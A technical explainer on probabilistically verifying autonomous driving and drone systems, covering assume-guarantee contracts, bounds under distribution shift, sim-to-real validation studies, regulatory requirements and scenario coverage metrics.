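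The rated conditions are good satellite reception, a horizontal wind of at most 6 m/s, and limits on crosswind and vertical wind. Under these conditions, Vin and colleagues assume that both position estimates are accurate to within 0.3 m and that the drone follows its commands closely enough. They used Lean to prove the contracts for the filter and the controllers. The rated conditions cover 53% of the scenes, so the simulations concentrate on the other 47%.

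| | Braking, baseline | Braking, with rated conditions | Drone, baseline | Drone, with rated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs in the calculation | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Successes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

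The drone never failed in a simulation, so both of its bounds follow from the formula for clean runs. The bound is $0.001^{1/1752}$, or 99.61%, with 1,752 runs and $0.001^{1/3718}$, or 99.81%, with 3,718 scenes. The tool simulated almost the same number of runs in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the 1,980 scenes that it counted as successes based on the proofs and assumptions.

The comparison is therefore very sensitive to those assumptions. If the drone violated the contract in 0.4% of the scenes within the rated conditions, the advantage over the baseline would disappear. Vin and colleagues justify the assumption about the drone's movements by saying that wind-tunnel tests could establish it. The case study shows how the tool would use such results but doesn't include any.

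The shares of 35% and 53% are also properties of the Scenic programs. An operator in a rainy region would meet the braking system's rated conditions less often. Outside these conditions, the bound for perception is 93.34%, which allows a failure rate of up to 6.66%. If 90% of the operator's journeys fell outside them instead of 65%, the bound for perception would be

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.0666 \approx 94.0\%,$$

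and the bound for the whole car would be 93.0%. For the drone, the bound outside the rated conditions is 99.60%. Developers who publish a separate figure for each set of conditions make it possible for operators to do this calculation with their own shares. The figure for unrated conditions still depends on the program's assumptions about them, such as how often strong wind coincides with poor reception.

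### Other ways to put probabilities in contracts

The theory of probabilistic contracts is older than these tools. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) allowed each input of a contract to be either probabilistic or completely open. Such a contract could average over the weather but hold for every possible action of the driver in front, so its writer would not have to guess how often drivers brake hard.

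*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) places the probability inside the guarantee rather than on the whole contract. This changes the meaning. A guarantee that the probability of being too close is at most 1% at every time step is much weaker than a guarantee that 99% of runs never get too close. If violations at different steps were independent, a system that barely met the first guarantee would complete 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time.

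In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace most of the simulation with calculation. They applied their method to TaxiNet, the Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a painted line. Using a set of images, they counted how often the network gave each possible estimate for each true position and heading. They treated these frequencies as probabilities and combined them with a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, from which software can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line.

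They built separate models for bright and dark images because the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the vehicle had at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and pointing along it, the worst-case probability of an error over 40 time steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A model that pooled all the images gave 30.7%.

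The pooled figure describes a runway where the light can change at random at every time step, with as many dark moments as there were dark images in the dataset. If each run is entirely bright or entirely dark, and a share w of the runs is dark, the error probability is at most

$$(1-w) \times 3.0\% + w \times 55.1\%.$$

The risk is 5.6% at an airport where 5% of the runs take place in the dark, and 29% at one where half of them do. Using the pooled 30.7% for the first airport would overstate the risk more than fivefold.

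Watson and colleagues also provide a rule that needs no such shares. If every stretch of the journey has an error probability of at most ε, whatever the conditions, then k stretches in any order have an error probability of at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The rule requires that the starting conditions assumed for ε still hold at the end of each stretch. Since ε has to cover the worst conditions, the bound is often weak. If ε were one third, the bound for five stretches would be 87%.

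Analysing long journeys takes less computation with the Markov chain than with ScenicProver's simulations. But the chain treats the measured frequencies as exact, and it draws a new perception error at each step, based only on the aircraft's state and the light. The shadow that caused TaxiNet's errors in the afternoon stayed in the picture for many frames, and a chain of this kind would represent its effect as a series of unrelated errors. A full simulation reproduces such lasting effects if its sensor model includes them.

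A perception contract uses a set of possible estimates instead of probabilities. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that this set includes everything the real perception system might produce in at least part of the environment. If the controller is safe for every estimate in the set, the whole system is safe in that part. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they can only use recorded data to check that the perception system stays within the set. ScenicProver's assumptions about its sensors have the same limitation. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract alone also can't measure how safe the system is when the perception system breaks the contract. The weak merge partly addresses this problem by testing the system outside the conditions that the contract covers.

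### If the real distribution differs from the program

All the bounds in the two case studies apply to the distribution that the Scenic program and the simulator define. Vin and colleagues write that their verification "is sound for the simulated system" and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Part of the guarantee still holds if the engineer can bound how wrong the distribution is.

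One measure of the error is the total variation distance, which *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses to compare conditions at design time with those in use. If p is the modelled density and q the real one, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx.$$

The total variation distance d between the modelled and real distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Meeting the specification is one such event, so its real probability can be lower than the modelled one by at most d. If d is 0.05 for the braking system, the lower bound of 94.59% falls to 89.59%.

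In the cut-in example, replacing the uniform density of gaps with the linear one lowered the collision rate from 16.1% to 4.6%. The distance between these two distributions is 0.25. An engineer who measured 4.6% with the linear density could conclude that the rate under the uniform one is at most 29.6%. This bound is correct, but it is almost twice the actual rate of 16.1%.

Subtracting the distance greatly weakens a guarantee about rare failures. At a distance of 0.05, the drone's bound falls from 99.81% to 94.81%, so the allowed failure rate rises from 0.19% to 5.19%. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million would need a distance well below one in a million. Small differences between the model and reality can also accumulate during a run. If the modelled perception errors differ from the real ones by a distance of 0.001 at each time step, the distance over 100 steps can reach nearly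 0.1.

A limit on the ratio of the two densities works better for rare failures. Suppose no situation is more than K times as likely in reality as in the model, so that $q(x) \le K\,p(x)$ everywhere. If R(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\int R(x)\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; K\int R(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The failure rate can therefore grow by at most a factor of K. With K = 2, the drone's limit of 0.19% becomes 0.38%, and the braking system's 5.41% becomes 10.82%.

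The weakness of this approach is that K is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a situation that can occur in the real world. K is also infinite if the engineer uses the linear density for cut-ins and the real gaps are uniform, because the linear density approaches zero at 5 m. The engineer can combine the two kinds of limit. If the ratio stays below K except in situations with a total real probability of δ, the failure rate is at most δ plus K times the modelled rate. For the drone, K = 3 and δ = 0.1% give a maximum failure rate of 0.67%.

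The program does not determine d, K or δ. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) lets the user choose the permitted distance, since the real distribution is usually unknown. An example in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates a total variation distance of about 0.129 from data. A distance of that size would reduce the bound for the braking system to 81.7%.

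An engineer needs real observations to show that the error is small. By the formula for clean runs, it takes about 3 million independent real encounters, all inside the model, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in a million falls outside it.

Doubts about the data can make the requirement much stricter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many correct classifications a cautious assessor needs before accepting a claim about a classifier. In one of its models, no finite number of further correct classifications brings the assessor's confidence back to 95% after a single failure. Under the simpler Clopper–Pearson calculation, one failure raised the required number of runs by little more than half.

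Engineers can also collect data in a new environment and check whether the old model still fits. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this for systems with cameras in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Their model is similar to the Markov chain for TaxiNet, except that each probability is a Clopper–Pearson interval instead of a single number. Software finds the values within the intervals that make the system least safe, which gives a lower bound on its safety. They use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the old intervals. The result is a nested statement, such as a 90% chance that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs.

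Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and report that it reliably distinguished the original environment from changed ones. The method produces a separate figure for each state, which is a combination of position and speed. Taking the lowest figure is the cautious way to summarise them, but states with little data then lower the result, so the group recommends the median. The median can be high even if the fit is poor in nearly half of the states, and those may include the ones in which the car is most likely to fail.

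## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

ScenicProver's bounds apply to a simulated car. Before engineers can apply such a result to a real car, they need evidence that the scenario parameters, the agents' behaviour, the simulator and the conclusion about the system under test all match reality. In the cut-in, the gaps and speed differences the program generates should occur as often as in traffic, and the simulated driver should brake and accelerate as real drivers do after cutting in. The same commands should move the car as they would on a real road, and the sensors should return the same data. The system should also pass and fail the same tests in simulation and on the road.

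Evidence about one of the four is weak evidence about the others. For example, a simulated driver who brakes too hard makes collisions more likely, and simulated tyres with too much grip make them less likely. The two errors could cancel out and give the correct collision rate, but correcting only the tyres would then make the rate wrong.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real fault, from false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94% measured or validated something, but only 61 combined measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't necessarily show which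 simulator errors change a test's result.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

The most direct check is to run the same tests in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They drove around part of the site collecting lidar data and photographs, which they used to build a detailed 3D model of the roads, kerbs and buildings. They loaded this digital twin into the LGSVL simulator and used the same road maps in the simulator and the real car.

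In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program drew three values uniformly: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The walking speed was 1 m/s, and the starting positions were fixed. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead had to be more than 40 cm from the bumper.

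VerifAI generated 1,294 tests, and the simulated car violated the specification in 2% of them. The group plotted the results and picked seven tests for the track: two unsafe ones (F1 and F2), three marginal ones that were safe but had unsafe neighbours (M1 to M3), and two with only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). They left out a set of failures with long starting delays because these were harder to stage with the track equipment.

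The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software from January 2019. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment couldn't start the dummy when the car came within a set distance, as the group had wanted, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

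| Test | Result in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Marginally safe | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Marginally safe | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Marginally safe | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
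| S1 | Clearly safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Clearly safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and that 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These are percentages of runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15) rather than of tests. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 24.5% to 91.5% for the first and 68.1% to 99.8% for the second. They may be too narrow, because they treat repeated runs of the same test as independent.

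The simulations predicted the track results to some extent. If the two were unrelated, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among F1 and F2 less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent runs. But a larger simulated margin did not reliably mean a safer run on the track. M3 had the second-largest distance in simulation, yet it was the only test classed as safe in simulation that failed on the track. One run of S1, which had only safe neighbours, came within 29 cm of the limit.

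The false-confidence rate matters more than the 93.3% might suggest. If the two percentages held for all 1,294 tests, the share of unsafe tests on the track would be

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 7.8\%,$$

almost four times the simulated rate, and more than 80% of those failures would come from tests that were safe in simulation. The true share is probably lower, since 10 of the 15 safe runs came from the marginal tests, which the group had chosen for being close to failures. The clearly safe tests had no failures in five runs, but five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

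The same test could also fail for different reasons. In one run of F1, Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The group attributed four of the six unsafe runs to such planning faults, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of where the dummy would go. An engineer who only compared pass/fail results would think both F1 failures confirmed the same simulated failure.

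The study tested the simulator and the conclusion, but not the other two parts of the environment model. The pedestrian followed the same script in simulation and on the track, so the track runs provide no evidence about how often people hesitate while crossing or how they react when a car edges towards them.

### How far apart the trajectories were

Some of the differences came from the track equipment, since a hand-triggered dummy doesn't start exactly on time. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out the pedestrian's actual timing and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which allows one trace to run slightly ahead of or behind the other. If x and y are the two traces and r is a function that shifts the timing, the distance is

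$$d(x,y) = \inf_r \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\; \sup_t \|x(t)-y(r(t))\|\Big).$$

The distance is the larger of the largest time shift and the largest position error, with r chosen to minimize this value. Two traces that differ by 1 m at a single point, or by 1 second throughout, have a distance of 1.

The distance between the real path and its simulations, measured at the point where they differed most, averaged 5.1 to 10.9 depending on the run, and was largest in the run with the collision. A second measure, which averages over the whole path, gave 0.9 to 1.4. The simulated paths therefore looked similar overall but were several metres or seconds off at their worst. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly.

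A bound on the simulator's worst error would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to the track. If the car's position could be off by 5 m and everything else were exact, the minimum distance in a simulated run would have to exceed 7.5 m to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. None of the seven tests reached 6 m. The group concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

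The repeated simulations also differed from each other, by an average Skorokhod distance of 1.1 to 3.7. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. For one of the F1 runs, the simulations were 3.3 apart on average and 5.1 from the real path. A single simulation of that test could match the real run poorly just because Apollo behaved differently. Because of this variation, a test near the limit of safety may be safe in one simulation and unsafe in the next.

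### Searching recordings for a simulated failure

Track tests are too slow to check hundreds of simulated failures. If the suspected fault is in the perception software, engineers can instead search for real recordings of the same situation and check whether the software fails on them too. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the scenario's Scenic program as the search query.

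The search needs recordings with labels that give each object's type, position and heading, as well as a road map. A label ℓ matches a program P if there is a way C of assigning each object in the program to a different labelled object such that

$$p_P(\ell \circ C) > 0,$$

where $p_P$ is the probability density that the program defines. In other words, the program could have generated the scene. The label may contain other objects, and the comparison ignores any property that appears only in the program or only in the label.

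The algorithm has four steps:

1. It assigns labelled objects to the objects in the program, for example the second car in the label to `other`.
2. It sorts the properties so that each comes after those it depends on. The ego's position comes first, then its heading, then the other car's position.
3. For each property in turn, it asks an SMT solver whether the program could produce the recorded value. (An SMT solver is software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.) If so, the algorithm fixes the property at that value and moves on. If not, it tries a different assignment and skips any that repeat the part that failed.
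4. Once all the properties fit, it checks the program's hard requirements.

Going through the properties one at a time keeps each problem small. A single formula for the whole program quickly becomes too large to solve.

A program written to generate tests may work poorly as a query for finding matching real scenes. The cut-in program places the other car exactly 2.7 m to the side of the ego. If a label puts a real car at 2.64 m, the program could never have generated that scene, so it doesn't match. The engineer would have to replace 2.7 with a range, such as 2.2 to 3.2 m, which also allows for errors in the labels.

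Kim and colleagues tried five queries on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and asked three people to do the same search by eye. The table gives the number of images that all three people chose.

| Query | Found by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Ego driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
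| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| A car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image the people had agreed on, plus 12 correct ones they had missed. It also returned 8 wrong images for the first query because of errors in the labels, such as a pedestrian recorded in the intersection who was actually on the pavement. Each query took 7 to 40 minutes, and all five together took longer than the hour or so a person needed, although the computer can run unattended.

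The group evaluated only the search. They did not test whether perception software that failed in a simulator also failed on the matching images. With so few matches, that test would often be inconclusive. If the software detected both vehicles correctly in all 7 images from the second query, its failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The search found no matches for the cut-in, so there was nothing to test. This doesn't show that cut-ins are unrealistic, because if the 700 images were independent, such scenes could still make up as many as one in 230.

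Matches are also not weighted by probability, so a scene that the program generates once in a million runs counts the same as a typical one. The matching images show how the software handles the situations that the recording vehicles happened to meet, and those situations may be much more or less common in the recordings than in the program's output.

### Matching behaviour over time

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to videos. The labels also contain a set of possible manoeuvres for each road user at every time step, such as following a lane or turning left. The software translates each Scenic behaviour into a state machine, similar to the automaton in RoadLogic. It then steps through the recording and keeps only the states that agree with the labels. If no state is left for one of the agents, that stretch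 of video doesn't match the scenario.

In one program, a car changes lanes to avoid a stationary car once the distance between them falls below a random value between 1 and 15 m. A recorded car 10 m from the stationary one matches the program whether it changes lanes or stays in its lane, since the random value might be 12 or 8. At 20 m, it matches only if it stays in its lane. To keep the search manageable, programs can't store values for later use, so they can't represent a driver whose braking strength is drawn at random once and kept for the whole run.

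The group tested four queries on five videos each. The algorithm was right on 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. The language models received the scenario descriptions in English and also had to identify the road users. With only 20 videos, the algorithm's true accuracy could be from 56% to 94%. The language models date from 2024, so the comparison is out of date. The algorithm's main practical advantage is speed. It took about 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for Claude and 41 for GPT-4o.

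The algorithm's errors came from the manoeuvre labels, which a neural network had predicted. In one video, the labels for a car turning left switched to a right turn. The number of road users also limits the algorithm. With eight, there are 8! = 40,320 possible assignments, and the search timed out after 10 seconds.

Recordings can confirm that software misses a pedestrian or predicts the wrong path, but confirming a collision requires a track test or a road trial, because nobody in a recording reacts to the system under test.

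### Correcting simulations with a few real runs

Engineers can use a small number of real runs to correct an estimate from a large number of simulated ones. They run some tests both in the real world and in the simulator, subtract the average simulated result from the average real one, and add the difference to the original estimate. In a hypothetical example, a car comes too close to the other vehicle in 6% of 2,000 simulated cut-ins. The engineers then run another 100 cut-ins both ways, and the car comes too close in 9 on a track and 5 in the simulator. They add the difference of 4 percentage points to the 6% and estimate a real rate of 10%.

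How much this helps depends on how often the paired runs agree. If 4 of the 100 cut-ins were too close both on the track and in the simulator, 5 only on the track, and 1 only in the simulator, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.8 points. The 100 track runs alone give 9% ± 5.6 points. The 2,000 simulations improve the precision only slightly because most of the uncertainty comes from the correction.

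Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version. Let $F_i$ be the real result of paired test i, $G_i$ its simulated result and $G'_j$ the result of a test that they only simulated. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

The factor β determines how much weight the simulations get. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

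$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the simulations contribute nothing. If it is 1, the variance becomes Var(F)/(n + k), as if every simulation had been a real run.

The group, mostly from NVIDIA, applied this to real driving at intersections. They had 138 drives with a matching simulation and 781 further simulations, and wanted to know the average closest distance to another vehicle. Their simulator reconstructs recorded scenes, and the reported correlation was 0.995. The formula gives

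$$1-\frac{781}{919}\times 0.995^2 \approx 0.16,$$

which means a reduction in variance of about 84%, close to the 82.9% that the group measured. The real drives alone gave an average of 10.6 m, with a 95% margin of about ±2.0 m. The combined estimate was 9.6 ± 0.8 m. According to Luo and colleagues, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives.

For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimated average by 0.3%. The group then used some of the pairs of simulated and real results to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This increased the reduction to 6%. The group equates the improvement with running 38% more real tests, but the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about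 6% more tests would have given the same reduction.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) object that Sim2Val calculates its margins from a variance estimated on the same few pairs. That estimate can be too small, so the margins could miss the true value more often than they should. They tested this by running one simulator with two lighting settings and treating one setting as reality. Their method, SureSim, uses intervals valid for any number of runs, as long as each result lies between 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of paired estimate to other robot manipulation tasks.

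| Experiment | Correlation | Pairs | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val, closest distance at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | Variance down 82.9% |
| Sim2Val, four-legged robot | 0.07 | 200 | Variance down 0.3% |
| SureSim, robot arm with one-task software | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| SureSim, general software, four starting positions | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
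| SureSim, general software, three starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |

All these methods require the paired tests to be a random sample from the same distribution as the simulated ones. SureSim's experiments only approximate this, because the real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used models from online libraries. The seven GoMentum tests don't meet the requirement, because the group chose them by their results. If the group had picked 23 of the 1,294 tests at random, an average of only about 0.5 would have been unsafe in simulation. Engineers who want to confirm failures and also estimate their rate need two separate sets of track tests.

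The methods also can't establish that failures are very rare. If none of 138 real drives ends in a collision, the real collision rate could still be as high as 2.1%, and more simulations can't lower this limit unless engineers assume that the simulator would have shown any collisions missing from the real drives. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to averages and leave rare events to future work.

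### Why fidelity in one test may not carry over

The robot arm results show that a simulator's validation can depend on a single test condition. The last two rows of the table cover the same arm, software and simulator, but the correlation disappeared when Badithela and colleagues left out one of the four starting positions. That position was difficult both in reality and in simulation, which accounted for most of the agreement. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which objects the arm would fail to pick up. An engineer who had validated the simulator on all four positions would have overestimated how useful it was for those three.

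A simple error in the cut-in has a similar effect. Suppose the simulated tyres allow braking at 8 m/s² and the real ones only 7 m/s². The car cutting in is 10 m/s slower and holds its speed, and the system under test brakes as hard as it can after half a second. The gap shrinks by 5 m before braking and by another $10^2/(2a)$ m while braking at $a$ m/s², which adds up to 11.3 m in the simulator and 12.1 m on the road. In a cut-in at 20 m, the simulated and real cars both avoid a collision with about 8 m to spare, so the simulator looks accurate. At 12 m, the simulated car avoids a collision by less than 1 m, but the real one crashes.

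The same error doesn't matter for a system that never brakes harder than 5 m/s². Its gap closes by 15 m both in simulation and on the road, so it avoids a collision when the gap starts at 20 m and crashes when it starts at 12 m. Validating the simulator with this cautious system would not reveal the error, and engineers could then wrongly trust the simulator's results for the first system.

The same issue applies to sensors. At GoMentum, Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, so the track runs provide little evidence of how a system that relies on cameras would respond to the digital twin's images. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

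A system's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail without warning when it moves from simulated to real images. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), software estimated a spacecraft's orientation from pictures and gave a range, whose width was set using synthetic images, that was meant to include the true value 90% of the time. The ranges from one version of the software included the true orientation only 9–13% of the time on one set of real images and 21–27% on another. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that an operator wouldn't notice because the ranges still have a plausible size and shape.

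Some researchers try to validate a simulator for more than one task. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between simulated and real motion for every state and command in a given range, with a stated probability. In the tyre example, such a bound would have to cover full braking, so it would include the error that the cautious system never encounters. The bound covers only motion, so it wouldn't account for a camera that fails to detect the other car.

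### What regulators ask for

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers who use simulation as evidence must show that their tools are credible. The assessment looks at five properties:

- capability: what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
- accuracy: how well they reproduce the data they are supposed to match
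- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training the users need and how well the manufacturer manages the process
- fitness for purpose: whether the tools suit the assessment of this driving system in its ODD

The GoMentum comparison would be evidence mainly of the simulator's accuracy. It covers one right turn, one pedestrian and one driving system, so a manufacturer would need much more evidence to show that the simulator was fit for the whole operational design domain (ODD) of a city taxi.

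UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to show that a simulation tool is valid for each scenario in which they use it, and how its results correlate with physical tests. A tool validated for cut-ins at 20 m would therefore need further evidence before its results at 12 m could count.

Engineers would also benefit from a common way to report how simulated and physical tests compare. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *ASAM OpenX next level* (2026), the summary of a talk by ASAM's technology manager, lists Quantifying Simulation Quality among the association's future projects. A useful measure would have to specify the scenario, the system under test and the result the simulator should predict, because a single score for each simulator would hide differences like the one between the robot arm's starting positions.

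## Measuring how much of the environment is covered

A manufacturer that has validated its simulator for individual scenarios must still show that it has tested enough of them. A coverage percentage means little until someone specifies the space of situations it refers to. This can be the parameter space of a scenario program, the declared ODD, or everything vehicles encounter in actual use.

The cut-in program has two parameters, the gap and the speed difference, and engineers can test every part of their ranges. The ODD in the earlier example (motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h) also includes rain, tunnels, roadworks and merging lorries. Suppose its developers divide it into 10 types of event, 3 road conditions and 2 levels of light, which gives 60 combinations. A program for cut-ins on dry roads in bright light covers one of them, or 1.7% of the ODD, even if engineers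 test its full parameter ranges. Full coverage of the ODD would still leave out events that can happen on a real motorway but aren't among the 60 combinations, such as a ladder falling off a van or snow starting between two exits.

A similar distinction applies to databases of recorded scenarios. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes whether the scenarios cover the ODD from whether they cover everything in the driving data they came from. The paper uses the ISO 34503 term "target operational domain" for the conditions that a vehicle actually meets. It leaves how to measure the share of this domain that the ODD includes to future research.

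### Bins and crosses in the OpenSCENARIO DSL

Engineers can use the OpenSCENARIO DSL to collect coverage data during tests. They name a quantity, its range and the event at which to measure it, and a tool sorts the measured values into bins, which ASAM's *Coverage* calls buckets. For the cut-in, if the fields `gap` and `slower` hold the values at the end of the lane change, the code could be:

```
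cover(gap, unit: m, range: [5..40], every: 5)
cover(slower, unit: kph, range: [0..36], every: 9)
cover(gap_and_slower, items: [gap, slower])
```

The first line creates seven bins for the gap. The second creates four bins for the speed difference, each 9 km/h (2.5 m/s) wide. The third creates a cross, which has one bin for each of the 28 combinations of gap and speed difference.

Tests can fill the separate bins without including a single dangerous cut-in. For example, the system that collides whenever the gap in metres is less than twice the speed difference in metres per second passes seven tests with gaps of 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 m and speed differences of 1, 4, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 9 m/s, respectively. These tests fill every bin for the gap and every bin for the speed difference, but only 7 of the 28 bins in the cross. In three of the empty bins, every cut-in ends in a collision, so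 any tests that fill the whole cross will expose the fault. In three other empty bins, half of the cut-ins end in a collision, so a single test there could easily miss the fault.

The score also depends on the width of the bins. With one bin for the whole range of gaps and one for all speed differences, a single test would give 100%. Engineers can change the bins of an existing scenario without editing its file, or add an `ignore` condition that excludes some values. They can also set a target for the number of values in each bin. In an example from version 2.0.0, ASAM sets a target of at least 10 cut-outs to the left and 10 to the right.

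According to the coverage chapter of version 2.1.0, the score is the number of bins with observed values divided by the total number of bins, but this calculation is not part of the specification. Two tools can therefore calculate different scores from the same runs. If a bin has a target of 10 and only 4 values, one tool could count it as filled, another as 40% full and a third as empty. The current version, 2.2.0, still has a chapter on coverage. Its grammar, given in ASAM's *Language structure and syntax*, includes `cover` and also `record`, which stores other measurements such as the time to collision. ASAM's *Workflows for auditors/regulators*, an annex to the same version, lists a workflow for government agencies that want to see which parts of the operational domain a developer has verified, but the detailed description of this workflow is still missing.

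Some bins may stay empty because the system under test always brakes early, which keeps the gap at the end of the lane change above 10 m. As with requirements on whole runs, engineers can largely avoid this by measuring the gap at the start of the lane change.

### Combinations of parameter values

A cross of many parameters quickly becomes too large to fill. Ten parameters with five values each have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations. The drone simulation in ScenicProver takes 16 seconds per run. At that rate, one computer would need almost five years to run each combination once.

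Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering all the combinations of any t parameters, where t is usually 2 or 3. Mathematicians call a list of tests with this property a covering array. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. One test contains 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least

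$$\frac{1125}{45} = 25$$

tests. For triples, there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations, of which one test contains 120, so the minimum is 125. In general, a survey by Colbourn gives a lower bound of $v^t$ for parameters with v values each.

Ten parameters can't reach these minimums. According to a classification by SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six parameters with five values each. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 tests as the minimum for seven, so ten parameters need at least 29. To cover all triples, the tests that share any one value of the first parameter must cover all pairs of the other nine, which again takes at least 29 tests. The first parameter has five values, so covering all triples takes at least 5 × 29 = 145 tests. According to NIST, the American standards institute, the exact minimum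 is unknown for most array sizes.

Random sampling is less efficient. If a Scenic program draws all ten parameters independently and uniformly, each test has a 1 in 25 chance of containing a given pair of values. After 29 tests, about 69% of the pairs will have appeared on average. The expected number of missing pairs falls below one after about 170 tests. However, only the random tests give an estimate of the failure rate.

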